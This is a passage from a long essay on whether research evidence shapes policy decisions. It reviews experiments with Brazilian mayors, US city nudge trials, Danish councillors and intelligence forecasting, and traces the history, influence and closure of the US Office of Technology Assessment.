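The second experiment tested whether evidence changed what mayors did. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials in which such letters had worked. In Peru, for example, simple reminders raised tax compliance by 10%, and letters with a note that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited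 phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the uninvited group, 32% used some form of reminder, and attending the session raised this by about 10 percentage points.

This is unusually direct evidence that research changed policy, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 20 points. The estimate also applies only to mayors who attended. Most of those invited did not, so the invitation raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points.

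Other results make the effect more believable. The estimate was about the same whether the mayor or the finance staff answered the phone, and the staff had less reason to flatter the researchers. People in the municipalities whose mayors attended also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work. Electronic procurement, which the session did not cover, did not change, so the mayors who attended were probably not just claiming to have reformed everything.

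It is less clear what persuaded the mayors. Some may simply have learned that reminder letters exist. Others may have thought Harvard and Columbia, whose names were on the invitation, were advising them to use the letters, and might have followed that advice without any evidence. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They could not observe tax payments, so the belief that the new policy was an improvement depends on the earlier trials.

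This result supports the ignorance view. Mayors did not know about a useful policy, and more of them adopted it after researchers told them about it. Mayors who could not run again responded about as much as those who could, which counts against the view that politicians use evidence only to win elections. However, if the information was worth having, it is puzzling that so few mayors had found it before the researchers brought it to them.

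### Cities that ran their own trials

US cities that produced their own evidence often failed to use it. The Behavioural Insights Team, which started in Britain, helps governments test "nudges", which are small changes in how they word or present a message. Its North American office ran trials with city departments between 2015 and 2019. One trial compared a plainer letter about unpaid traffic fines with the old letter by counting how many people paid within three months. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) traced what happened after 73 of these trials in 30 cities.

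The conditions for using evidence were close to ideal. Each city's trials tested messages on its own residents, its staff had helped design the messages, and its lawyers had already approved them. The messages cost little and on average raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%. Yet when the researchers contacted the departments from 2021 onwards, they found that cities had gone on to use a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

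Whether a message had worked made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted it. They adopted 30% of the messages with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the rest. They adopted 38% of the messages in the top third by effect size and 17% of those in the bottom third, but there were so few trials that this gap could be due to chance.

Adoption did depend on whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. If it had, it adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases. If the message was new, the city kept it in 6 of 52 cases. The gap was about the same for emails as for paper, so the cost of postage does not explain it, and it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Before the results were public, 118 people, most of them researchers, predicted a gap of 11 percentage points on average, compared with the actual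 gap of 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A city that sends a yearly letter about business taxes already has staff and a date for sending it. The letter will go out anyway, so the city can use the better version. A new message stops when its trial ends unless somebody decides to send it again. In the trials of new messages where the city did not adopt the nudge, it sent nothing afterwards.

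Evidence seemed to influence cities' decisions when a routine was already in place. Among messages that already existed, cities adopted 90% of the new versions that had a significant benefit and 45% of the others. Among new messages, the paper's percentages imply that cities kept only 1 of the 23 successful ones. Two of the successful messages they did not keep had effects of more than 20 percentage points.

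Ignorance of the results is a poor explanation for why cities don't adopt successful messages. In 14 of the 15 cases where staff said they remembered a trial's result years later, they were right. When asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city employees ranked priority from their leaders highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One explained that if evaluation is not part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list".

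Whether a message was new or existing was not randomly assigned, so departments that already wrote to residents may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The finding also depends on only 21 trials of existing messages. Still, the gap is very large, and controlling for message type, policy area and staff seniority did not shrink it.

The trials may have had some influence that these figures don't measure. After about a fifth of them, city staff said they had used similar wording elsewhere or run trials of their own, and this was more common when the original trial had succeeded. This resembles what Weiss called conceptual use, and as usual the only evidence for it is the officials' own account. If the cities had adopted every message that worked, the average outcome would have improved by 2.7 percentage points, but what they actually adopted improved it by 0.9.

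### Why both results can hold

Brazil looks like a success and the US cities look like a failure partly because the researchers measured different things. Hjort and colleagues compared informed mayors with uninformed ones, while DellaVigna and colleagues counted how many informed cities acted. The Brazilian result can be converted to a similar measure. About 68% of the uninvited municipalities did not use reminders. If the mayors who attended the session were otherwise much like the uninvited ones, attending led about 15% of those who would not have used reminders to adopt them. The US cities kept 12% of their new messages. The comparison is rough because the US figure includes messages that had failed, but the two results no longer seem to conflict. In both countries, most officials who heard about a cheap policy they were not already using did not adopt it.

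Reminder letters were also easy to adopt. They bring in money, which Brazilian mayors badly wanted during a fiscal crisis, and the session included a template. A mayor could order the letters without a new law or much new spending, and few people would object. But the US messages were also cheap and uncontroversial, so these qualities are evidently not enough to get a policy adopted, and someone must also have the job of carrying it out.

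Routine may have mattered in Brazil as well. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that, among municipalities that already sent letters, the session persuaded about 42% to adopt the recommended wording, compared with a persuasion rate of about 3% for other changes. This is only suggestive, because a different model fits the data about as well and the original interviewers had not asked which letters were older than the convention. They also note that projects funded by the US aid agency were three times as likely to spread widely if they used existing distribution networks, though using an existing network is also cheaper.

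The US trials fit the institutions view better than either rival view. It predicted that the same kind of information would have different effects in places with different procedures. Ignorance cannot explain why staff dropped messages they knew had worked, and it is hard to see how forgetting to send a letter served anyone's interests.

### Good news and weak evidence

An official who believes a study and acts on it may still have misread it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports an experiment with 400 people, conducted at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, and by video call. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to families, on school enrolment. They then saw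 hypothetical results two percentage points better or worse than they had expected, and assigned probabilities again.

People adjusted their beliefs more towards good news than towards bad. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how imprecise an estimate is. Both findings depend somewhat on the analysis. Good news got 0.17 more weight than bad news when the researchers allowed for some noise in the answers. The difference was only 0.08, which could be chance, when they excluded everyone whose beliefs overshot the new result or moved away from it.

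The biases are modest after one study, but they do not disappear as evidence accumulates. Vivalt and Coville simulated what a typical participant would believe after six new studies. The participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, while an unbiased reader with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The range in which the participant expected the true effect to fall would also be about a third too narrow.

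Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But the experiment found no significant difference in how the two groups updated their beliefs, so employing more researchers would not obviously remove the biases. Changing how evidence is presented might help, since participants took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

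The evidence also affected how participants divided real money. The researchers asked them to split a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out the split chosen by one participant, who was selected by lottery. Larger estimated effects raised the share for cash transfers by 7 percentage points. Wide confidence intervals lowered that share by 8 points and raised the share for further research by about 6, but did not weaken participants' response to large effects.

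The Brazilian officials showed no general tendency to favour good news, so that bias is less certain than the neglect of precision. The difference may arise because they saw real results, not hypothetical ones, and gave a single estimate instead of a spread of probabilities. The neglect of precision appears in both experiments and in a larger study. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* describes three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. These politicians gave less credit to imprecise estimates, to correlations and to samples that researchers had picked for convenience. Even so, most treated unreliable evidence as informative, and when the claimed effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence did. More professional politicians were no better at telling weak evidence from strong.

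Listening to evidence may not improve officials' decisions if they respond more to the size of a claim than to the quality of the evidence for it. Early studies of a new technology are often small, and its developers have reason to publicise the ones that find large benefits, so these officials could end up worse informed by paying attention to research.

### Evidence that contradicts a political position

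Privatisation divides politicians in a way that early childhood programmes and school meals do not. In November 2014, political scientists invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. They first asked them whether public bodies or private firms should deliver public services. Later they showed the councillors made-up figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools, and asked which school had done better.

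The question had a correct answer, because one school had satisfied 84% of its parents and the other 75%. The table gave numbers of parents, so the councillors had to work out the proportions. Some councillors saw the schools labelled only A and B, while others saw one labelled public and the other private, and the researchers varied which had the better figures. The unlabelled version let the researchers check whether people with certain views were just worse at arithmetic.

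According to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, Danish councillors tended to misread figures when the correct answer went against their views on public and private provision of services. The pattern was the same for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and largely the same among ordinary voters. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to reach the conclusion one prefers.

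The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the influence of prior attitudes, since a long list of figures that all favour one supplier should be hard to explain away. In a further experiment, however, prior attitudes had more influence on the answers of councillors who were given more evidence. One possible reason is that a longer table gives a motivated reader more figures to choose from. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to overcome political resistance by adding evidence to a report.

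Another possible remedy is to make people justify their reading of the evidence. Christensen and Moynihan found that this made Danish voters less biased, but not politicians. Politicians might differ because politics attracts people who resist correction, or because the job makes them so. The voters most interested in politics improved the most, which counts against the first explanation. Politicians get a lot of practice at defending positions, and a demand for reasons may just prompt them to do it again. The result also casts some doubt on the proposal that analysts should have to explain why they disagree with a forecast, although analysts do not have voters to satisfy.

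The Danish experiments used invented figures, and nothing depended on the answers. A councillor who misreads a table in a survey might read it properly, or ask an official to, before closing a school. Still, the results differ from those in Brazil, where Hjort and colleagues tested whether officials put more weight on results that confirmed their expectations and found, if anything, the opposite. People seem much more willing to be wrong about how well a programme works, which the Brazilian officials had expectations about, than about how society should be run, which the Danish councillors had commitments about.

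### Probabilities as numbers

Ciocca and colleagues argued that words such as "likely" leave officials unsure what analysts mean. Many security agencies still prefer such words to numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood as percentages. One reason is a fear that numbers look more scientific than they are and will make leaders overconfident.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that decision-makers who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. They tested 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public recruited online. The results contradict the fear that numbers create an illusion of rigour, which would make people readier to act and less interested in finding out more.

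A possible explanation is that a number makes the chance of failure hard to overlook. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". That could mean an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance, and President Obama would have needed to know which it was to judge whether sending the soldiers was worthwhile.

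Estimating probabilities as numbers made the participants more overconfident, especially those who were poor at the task to begin with. Training may correct this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

These were surveys, so they cannot show that a president or a general would behave the same way. Greater caution is also not always an improvement, because hesitating can be a mistake when an action is worth taking at the stated odds. But the experiments remove one common objection to giving officials numerical forecasts, at least when someone else makes the forecasts.

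### From tax letters to new technologies

Evidence is mostly harder to use in decisions about a contested technology than in these cases. A city learns within three months whether people have paid their fines, but a government that restricts a new class of chemicals may wait decades to see the effects. It also cannot run 73 small trials first, so it has to rely on models, small early studies and comparisons with older technologies. The experiments suggest that officials are poor at judging evidence of such uneven quality.

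Authority is also less concentrated in a legislature than in a mayor's office. A Brazilian mayor who was persuaded could order the letters the next day, but a persuaded legislator has one vote among hundreds, and the other members may not have read the study.

Decisions about technology also usually have higher stakes. Reminder letters have no organised opponents, but a decision about a profitable technology creates winners and losers who can afford lawyers. On the interests view, evidence should matter less in such cases. The Danish results fit that prediction but do not test it very well, because the researchers varied the suppliers' labels, not what anyone stood to gain or lose. Road maintenance is much less political than schools, yet the councillors showed the same bias on both. A better test would give the same research to officials with a lot at stake and similar officials with little.

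Politicians may be more open to evidence about a new technology before parties have taken sides, because they have no position to defend. They may then respond more like the Brazilian officials did to studies of young children than like the Danish councillors did to evidence about private schools. But a new technology often has no agency, budget or yearly review through which anyone could act on the evidence. By the time these exist, the parties and the industry may have settled positions. If the experimental findings also apply to new technologies, they add to Collingridge's dilemma, since officials would be most open to persuasion when their institutions were least able to act.

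New evidence is easier to use when the technology is established. An agency that already reviews every pesticide licence at fixed intervals has something like the city's yearly letter, and can consider new evidence about a pesticide at the next review. For a new class of technology, somebody would have to create the review first.

In the earlier arithmetic, a safety test that was right 80% of the time was worth 34 to a regulator who always heeded its warnings. If regulators heeded warnings as often as US cities adopted changes to existing messages, the test would be worth about 23. If they heeded warnings only as often as cities adopted new messages, it would be worth about 4, and even a perfect test only about 7. A regulator would probably take a safety warning more seriously than a city takes a reminder letter, so the true loss may be smaller. But regulators may also face industry lobbying,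 which the cities did not, and that could make the loss larger.

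## Did technology assessment offices change what legislatures decided?

The US Office of Technology Assessment worked for more than two decades in a setting where authority was divided, stakes were high and results were slow. The experiments with mayors and councillors mostly left out these conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. The office's own staff and several political scientists have tried to find out what Congress did with them.

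### From request to report

Emilio Daddario, whose subcommittee developed the idea of a technology assessment office, wanted it to do more than give advice. By the mid-1960s he was worried about technology's side effects, especially on the environment, and hoped that Congress could learn to anticipate them. Some business leaders suspected that this meant regulation, and critics called it "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies were too complicated for any committee to trace a technology's effects, and that Congress should charge polluters a fee instead. When the bill reached the House floor in 1972, a member objected that its supporters had called the office's board a "policymaking body", and they replied that the office would only supply information. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress then controlled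 the office so tightly that it answered requests and never became an independent monitor of new technology.

The office's bipartisan board appointed its director and could end the director's term early. Only the board, the director and committee chairs could start a study, so most members of Congress could not request one. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, the former assistant director Peter Blair recalls that many board members were also committee chairs. When the office's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of priorities for longer-range work, the chairs thought this work would take staff away from the studies they wanted. They preferred help with current business to the early warning called for in the 1972 Act.

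A typical study had a team of two to six staff, who held workshops, hired contractors, consulted an advisory panel representing a range of interests, and sent drafts through several rounds of outside review. Contractors wrote most of the early reports, but congressional staff found these too technical, so the office's own staff took over the writing. A finished report described a problem and set out options for Congress, usually without recommending one.

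Few members read the full reports. The office produced one-page versions that its staff called "Senator-sized summaries". The staff of committees that had commissioned a study often read it closely and briefed their members. Staff in ordinary members' offices did this much less.

### What the office's staff found in 1993

In 1992 John Gibbons, director of the Office of Technology Assessment, authorised five staff members to review the office's policy analysis. They examined 18 reports and collected opinions from congressional staff, outside experts and the office's own project directors. The managers of the office's nine programmes had chosen the reports, two from each programme, so the sample probably overstates the quality of the office's work. The resulting review, *Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), is unusually frank, perhaps because the staff were writing for colleagues.

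Nearly everyone the reviewers consulted thought highly of the office, and several called it the best group of its kind, but congressional staff were less happy with the wait. An assessment took 24 months on average, the length of a Congress, so a committee that requested one on the first day of a new Congress would typically receive it as that Congress ended, when any bill that had not passed would die. Sometimes the committee was at fault for asking too late. The office could work faster when it had to, and had quickly produced good reports on lunar and Mars exploration and on car fuel economy, both under experienced directors who already knew something about the subject.

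A report that arrived on time could still be hard to use. Most of the congressional staff had time to read only the summary and wanted to look up the supporting detail when a question arose, but eight of the 18 reports had no index. In some reports, the reviewers could hardly locate the findings and options. Several staff said that if a report was difficult to read, they might put it aside for one of the many other documents on their desks.

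The reviewers found lapses of objectivity in seven reports. Most were omissions, such as a report that considered how to carry out a policy without giving reasons to adopt it. One report was so one-sided that it could be accused of advocacy. Nobody the reviewers consulted accused the office of consistently favoring one party. However, one outside expert complained that its options usually involved more federal intervention, and only a few of the 18 reports offered options for less. The reviewers thought this was understandable in an office that wrote for Congress, but they warned that it could look like ideological bias, which proved to be a serious risk two years later.

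Many reports were weakest in the part closest to a decision, the analysis of options. About eight of the 18 had little or no analysis of what each option would cost, how well it would work and what might go wrong. Project directors admitted that they had spent more time describing the problem. When the reviewers asked how they had developed the options, the most common answers were staff brainstorming and "project directors sitting and thinking". The regulator in the earlier example needed to know the consequences of each choice as well as the risk, and a report can estimate the risk well but include little about those consequences.

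The reviewers rated policy analysis higher in the 13 reports that started from an existing problem than in the five that started from a technology. They gave this difference little weight because the sample was small, and suggested that existing problems may be easier to analyse than future ones. If the difference is real, the office was less helpful when it started from a technology, which was the work Congress had created it to do.

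These findings mostly support the institutions view. The office had plenty of knowledge and a good reputation, and the most common complaints were about timing, format and fit with the decisions that committees faced. The reviewers said little about actual influence. A footnote mentions several laws that Congress passed about five years after a report, with "many markings" of the office's work, but it gives no examples. This pattern could reflect slow conceptual use of the reports, or the office and Congress could both have listened to the same experts.

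### How committees used analysis

Weiss interviewed committee staff and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage. She thought the way Congress is organised discouraged the use of analysis. More professional staff and active support agencies were encouraging it. Her interviews support the interests view of what staff did with analysis. They also give some support to the institutions view, because staff took a study more seriously when they knew and trusted the people behind it. The office's neutrality and long contact with committees would have helped staff know and trust its people.

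Whiteman (1997), in *Congress and Policy Analysis*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In 1985–86 he followed 92 congressional offices as they looked for information on one of four issues, and carried out 318 interviews. He found that staff knew about and used policy analysis more than most earlier studies had suggested. On the issues the Office of Technology Assessment had studied, its work was among the important sources.

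Other researchers are more sceptical. Patashnik (2019) writes in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* that studies uniformly find that analysis reports have little independent effect on what Congress decides. *The paradox of policy analysis* starts from the question of why society pays for so much analysis if policymakers do not use it to make better decisions. Its data on congressional committees from 1985 to 1994 fit the idea that analysis has legitimate uses other than solving problems.

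These results are compatible because Whiteman measured awareness and use, while Patashnik asks whether decisions would have been different without the analysis. A staff member who quotes a report in a briefing has used it, even if the member of Congress had already decided how to vote. In terms of the five steps, the office was good at getting its work to people with authority, and they seem often to have believed it. It is less clear whether the work changed their decisions, and looking at particular cases helps to answer that.

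### Coal pipelines and the railways

A coal slurry pipeline carries crushed coal mixed with roughly its own weight of water. In the 1970s several companies wanted to build long ones, but the pipelines would have had to cross land owned by railways, which carried about two thirds of American coal and did not want a competitor. The pipeline companies asked Congress for eminent domain, the power to take rights over private land in return for compensation. In 1976 three committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment for a study to help them judge the bills that would grant this power. The resulting study, *Technology assessment of coal slurry pipelines*, compared the cost of pipelines and trains, examined the effects on railways, water supplies and towns along the tracks, and considered whether eminent domain should come from the federal government or the states.

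In *Coal Slurry Pipelines*, Ott summarises the main findings. Pipelines were the cheapest way to move coal under certain conditions, and existing regulation did not ensure that the choice between pipelines and railways would be the best one for society. Pipelines were unlikely to change the country's coal use much. There was enough unused water for them, but the companies might not have a legal right to it.

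The pipeline industry emphasised the savings. A trade journal item was titled *OTA (U. S. Office of Technology Assessment) cites savings of coal-slurry lines*, which leaves out the conditions. The railways' other arguments included the pipelines' use of water and the claim that the pipeline companies did not need new powers. One pipeline company had gone to court over 65 railway crossings between Wyoming and Arkansas and won every case. The pipeline's supporters replied that those victories depended on the terms of old land grants in the West and would not help in the East. President Reagan favoured the pipelines but opposed giving them federal powers because he thought the matter belonged to the states.

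The House rejected the coal slurry pipeline bill in September 1983 by 235 votes to 182, according to *Coal Slurry Pipelines* (Hardesty and Shipper, 1984). Hardesty and Shipper, who supported the pipelines, say the railways had blocked similar bills in state legislatures year after year. The railways were the better-organised industry, and they won even though Congress had had a careful answer to its question for about five years.

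This is weaker support for the interests view than it looks, because the study did not clearly favour either side. A member who read it could have concluded that pipelines would save some customers money without doing much for national energy supplies, and that this was a poor reason to let companies take land. The defeat also does not show that the study had no influence. The bill would have passed if 27 members had switched sides, and nobody knows how many votes the study changed in either direction. The case is better evidence for Sarewitz's point that facts do not settle a dispute over who should gain and who should decide.

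### A vaccine, and whether the office saved money

The link between a report and a law is clearer for an assessment of a vaccine. When Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, it excluded immunisations. In April 1978 a study in the Office of Technology Assessment's fellowship programme began to examine the costs and benefits of a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia, and whether Medicare should pay for it. Reviewers encouraged a broader study, which became the office's *A Review of Selected Federal Vaccine and Immunization Policies* in 1979. Congress referred to the report when it debated whether Medicare should cover the vaccine, and coverage began in 1981.

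The study addressed a specific choice, arrived before the decision, and included the analysis of costs and effects that many of the office's later reports lacked. Few people had reason to oppose it. This is about as close as the record comes to a study directly influencing a decision, although a reference to it in debate does not prove that members would have voted differently without it.

*Adult Immunization Priorities in the United States* cites work by the office from 1979 and 1981 among the studies showing that pneumococcal and influenza vaccines were both cost-effective for people over 65. Yet Medicare did not cover influenza vaccine for all its elderly members until 1993, about a decade later than pneumococcal vaccine. The programme, the patients and the source of the analysis were the same for both vaccines, so good evidence of cost-effectiveness was evidently not enough to bring about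 a quick decision.

The case also shows why claims that such an office "saves money" need care. A cost-effective treatment produces enough health for its price, but it can still raise total spending. Suppose, with invented figures, that vaccinating a group of people costs Medicare $10,000, avoids $6,000 in hospital bills and adds two years of healthy life across the group. Medicare spends an extra $4,000, or $2,000 for each healthy year. Most people would call that a good decision, though it doesn't save money. Preventive care often works this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Coverage of Clinical Preventive Services* notes that the Congressional Budget Office had judged most proposals in this area to be a net cost to Medicare.

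In the debate over closing the office, Representative Henry Hyde said that an objective source of scientific information could save Congress "millions and billions". The office cost about $22 million a year. If Congress is considering a $1 billion programme that would achieve nothing, a report that raises the chance of cancellation by 2.2 percentage points saves an expected $22 million, enough to fund the office for a year. So the office quite plausibly paid for itself, but nobody could prove it, because a two-point change in the likely outcome of a single vote is undetectable. A mistaken report could also cost as much as a good one saved, by making Congress slightly more likely to drop a valuable programme.

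### Electricity, clean air and missile defence

Blair's favourite example is electricity. In the 1980s Congress was considering more competition in the power industry, and most utilities told John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible, that this would make the system collapse. The office concluded that competition was technically manageable if Congress introduced it carefully. Dingell was grateful, and the industry later became more competitive. Blair ran the office's energy programme, so he is not a neutral judge of its success, but he describes a plausible way for a report to matter. It removed a technical objection that one side had been using and left Congress to decide whether competition was desirable. The office's technical finding does not show whether consumers were better off afterwards.

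The office also helped with the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s. After it published its first assessment, staff from both parties on the relevant committees asked its analysts how particular provisions would affect particular states. Members wanted to know the effects on their own constituents, which fits the interests view. But both parties accepted the same analysts' answers, which fits the institutions view of how legislators come to share a set of facts. The personal contact after publication may have been more useful than the report.

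Missile defence went very differently. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The office published a background paper on it by the physicist Ash Carter in 1984, and critical assessments in 1985 and 1988. Blair says the question of whether the system would work was narrow and technical, and that the evidence at the time showed fairly clearly that it would not work as first envisioned.

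Opponents did not accept the office as neutral. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had praised its quality controls but accused at least one of its divisions of putting the goal of discrediting the missile defence programme ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the 1984 paper's accuracy. Gibbons asked three other analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

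The clearest difference between the missile defence study and the other two is that missile defence had become a cause for one party and its president. Differences in design cannot easily explain the different responses, because all three studies came from the same office under the same rules. The amount of money at stake does not explain them well either, because electricity and air pollution also involved huge sums. The interests view therefore fits these cases best, with a slight change. Legislators seem to have accepted unwelcome analysis when the conflict was between regions or industries, and rejected it when the conflict was between the parties. Three cases are too few to prove this, especially since two rest largely on a former official's memory.

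### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government, including Congress. House Republican leaders proposed to stop funding the office. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but said that other bodies, such as the Congressional Research Service and GAO, could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that the other agencies were already busy. Amo Houghton, a Republican who supported the office, proposed cutting 50 of its 190 jobs, reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million, and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee thought the merger would harm the Research Service, and the plan failed. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office.

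Critics had complained for years about slow reports, duplication and liberal bias. Blair attributes the closure more to the office's lack of support outside the committees than to the missile defence reports. About a third of the members were new in 1995, and many had never heard of the office. The committee chairs who knew its work had just lost their positions. The closure was also a convenient symbol, since Republican leaders could say they had abolished a whole agency while cutting only about 1% of the legislative budget. GAO survived despite far larger cuts.

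Supporters of the interests view can point out that powerful people abolished an office that gave them little and had sometimes embarrassed their side. Supporters of the institutions view can reply that the office was badly designed, because it answered only to committee chairs and had no way to win the loyalty of everyone else. Bimber describes neutrality as the office's survival strategy. That strategy failed when control of Congress changed after decades of mostly Democratic rule, which is relevant to both views.

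The closure is harder to explain on the ignorance view. Members who felt short of technical advice would be unlikely to have given up a respected source of it to save 1% of their budget, unless they expected to get the same advice elsewhere. Packard said they would get it elsewhere. Congress turned to the National Academies more often at first, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. A legislature that badly missed the office's information would probably have kept looking for a replacement.

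### Hearings after the office closed

The closure also allows a comparison between committees that had relied on the office and those that had not. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. For this question they used House hearings on legislation between 1987 and 2000. Energy and Commerce and the science committee had used the office heavily, making 55 requests for reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee had made only one.

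The researchers measured how the choice of witnesses changed after the closure at the two committees that had used the office heavily, then subtracted the change at the other committees. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all committees equally. It assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends if the office had stayed open, which is more plausible because they did so before 1995.

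Ban and colleagues found that after the office closed, outside researchers made up a smaller share of witnesses at the committees that had used it heavily. Before the closure, witnesses from universities and think tanks made up 7.3% of the total on average. The heavy users' share then fell by at least 24% of that figure relative to other committees, or about 1.8 percentage points. This drop continued in later Congresses, while a fall in the total number of witnesses did not. A plausible explanation is that the office's staff had helped committees find suitable scientists and make sense of what they said, though committees might also have been expected to invite more outside experts to replace the internal ones they had lost.

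The result favours the institutions view. Internal and external expertise seem to have been complements, so that losing the office reduced committees' use of outside experts. If committees had used the office simply to fill gaps in their knowledge, its closure should have sent them looking for other experts. Without someone to judge competing claims, another expert opinion may be more trouble than it is worth. Blair made a similar point when Dana Rohrabacher suggested that members could just listen to scientists directly. He replied that he needed "a house inspector", someone independent who could judge all the competing information.

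The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because only two committees were heavy users. Anything else that happened to those two after 1995, such as a new chair with little interest in academics, would look like an effect of the closure. With so few committees, standard methods also tend to understate the uncertainty. Congress cut staff on every committee at the same time, but the cuts may have done more damage where hearings were technical and witnesses took longer to find. Ban and colleagues suggest that the staff cuts help explain why the committees could not replace what they had lost.

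Who testifies is also weak evidence of what influenced a decision. Committees often choose witnesses to promote a position, and a scientist who testifies may change nobody's mind. The same study found that committees invited more researchers when they had no particular bill in front of them, and more unions and trade associations once they did. This suggests that expert analysis is most likely to have influence before members commit to a position. House committees also heard from fewer government officials and more researchers when the president belonged to the other party. The interests view would predict this, since committees were replacing the expertise of an executive they opposed with expertise from elsewhere.

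### Europe's offices and a broader idea of impact

The European offices have had longer to build a record, but nobody has a comparison like the one between the House committees. In the early 2000s, several of the European offices took part in TAMI, a project on the methods and impact of technology assessment. It divided impact into changes in what people know, what opinions they hold and what they do. Each kind of change could concern the technology itself, its place in society or public policy, which makes nine categories, only one of which includes new laws.

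The typology realistically describes how a report can matter, and it covers conceptual use, which a search for changed votes would miss. But it is a lenient test, because almost any competent report will teach somebody something, so an office can claim an impact in at least one category without having affected a decision. For judging whether assessment improves what legislatures decide, the typology is more useful as a list of places to look than as a measure of success.

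A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German parliament's technology assessment office since 1990, but the office's influence on decisions would be hard to trace. In Germany, as in most parliamentary systems, the government drafts most important bills, and party discipline largely settles the votes. A report may have its effect when a ministry official reads it and changes a draft bill before members of parliament see it. If a report sets out several options without choosing one, nobody can compare its advice with the law that parliament passes. Members from different parties may also agree to commission a study because they already think the subject is important, in which case they might have acted without it.

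An office's survival is evidence that politicians accept it, but only weak evidence that it changes their decisions. The German office has lasted through several changes of government, while the US office closed after control of both chambers changed. Sharing control among parties may therefore protect an office better when those parties are used to governing in coalitions. But parliaments may also tolerate an inexpensive office because it rarely obstructs anyone.

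### The American office's successor

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final law did not include the money. Congress has mostly relied on GAO instead. In 2001 it set aside up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, and GAO chose to study the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints and face recognition, at the border. GAO consulted 35 outside experts at two meetings and published the assessment in November 2002, much faster than the old office's average. But it produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

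In 2019 GAO created a larger team for science and technology, with 49 analysts and plans for 140, close to the old office's limit of 143 employees. Unlike the old office, the team belongs to an agency that Congress needs for other purposes and would find hard to abolish. But according to Blair, GAO has not reproduced the peer review and access to outside advisers that made the old office's assessments strong. He also thinks that auditing a programme, which GAO does well, is a different skill from assessing a technology on which little has been published.

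The record of the old office suggests that timing, committee staff and contact with rank-and-file members matter at least as much as information, and GAO cannot provide all of these by hiring more analysts. The 2026 bill to revive the old office suggests that some members of Congress are dissatisfied with the present arrangement. Blair would accept either a new office or a stronger function inside an existing agency, but he thinks a revived office would have to serve rank-and-file members as well as committee chairs.

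## Do accurate forecasts reach the people who decide?

The Office of Technology Assessment could usually get a report to the committee that had asked for it. The US intelligence agencies had much less success getting forecasts to policymakers. Starting in 2010, they funded two large forecasting experiments. Both produced reasonably accurate probabilities, but hardly any appeared in the reports that policymakers read.

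### A market and a tournament

In 2010 the Director of National Intelligence's office and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, opened a prediction market on the government's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and its price is 60. An analyst who thinks the chance is 75% can expect to gain 15 points by buying it. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down, so the price serves as the traders' collective estimate of the probability.

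The analysts traded in points because real money could have created conflicts of interest. The Pentagon's research agency had dropped an earlier market in 2003 after critics called it gambling on terrorism. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts in the intelligence market.

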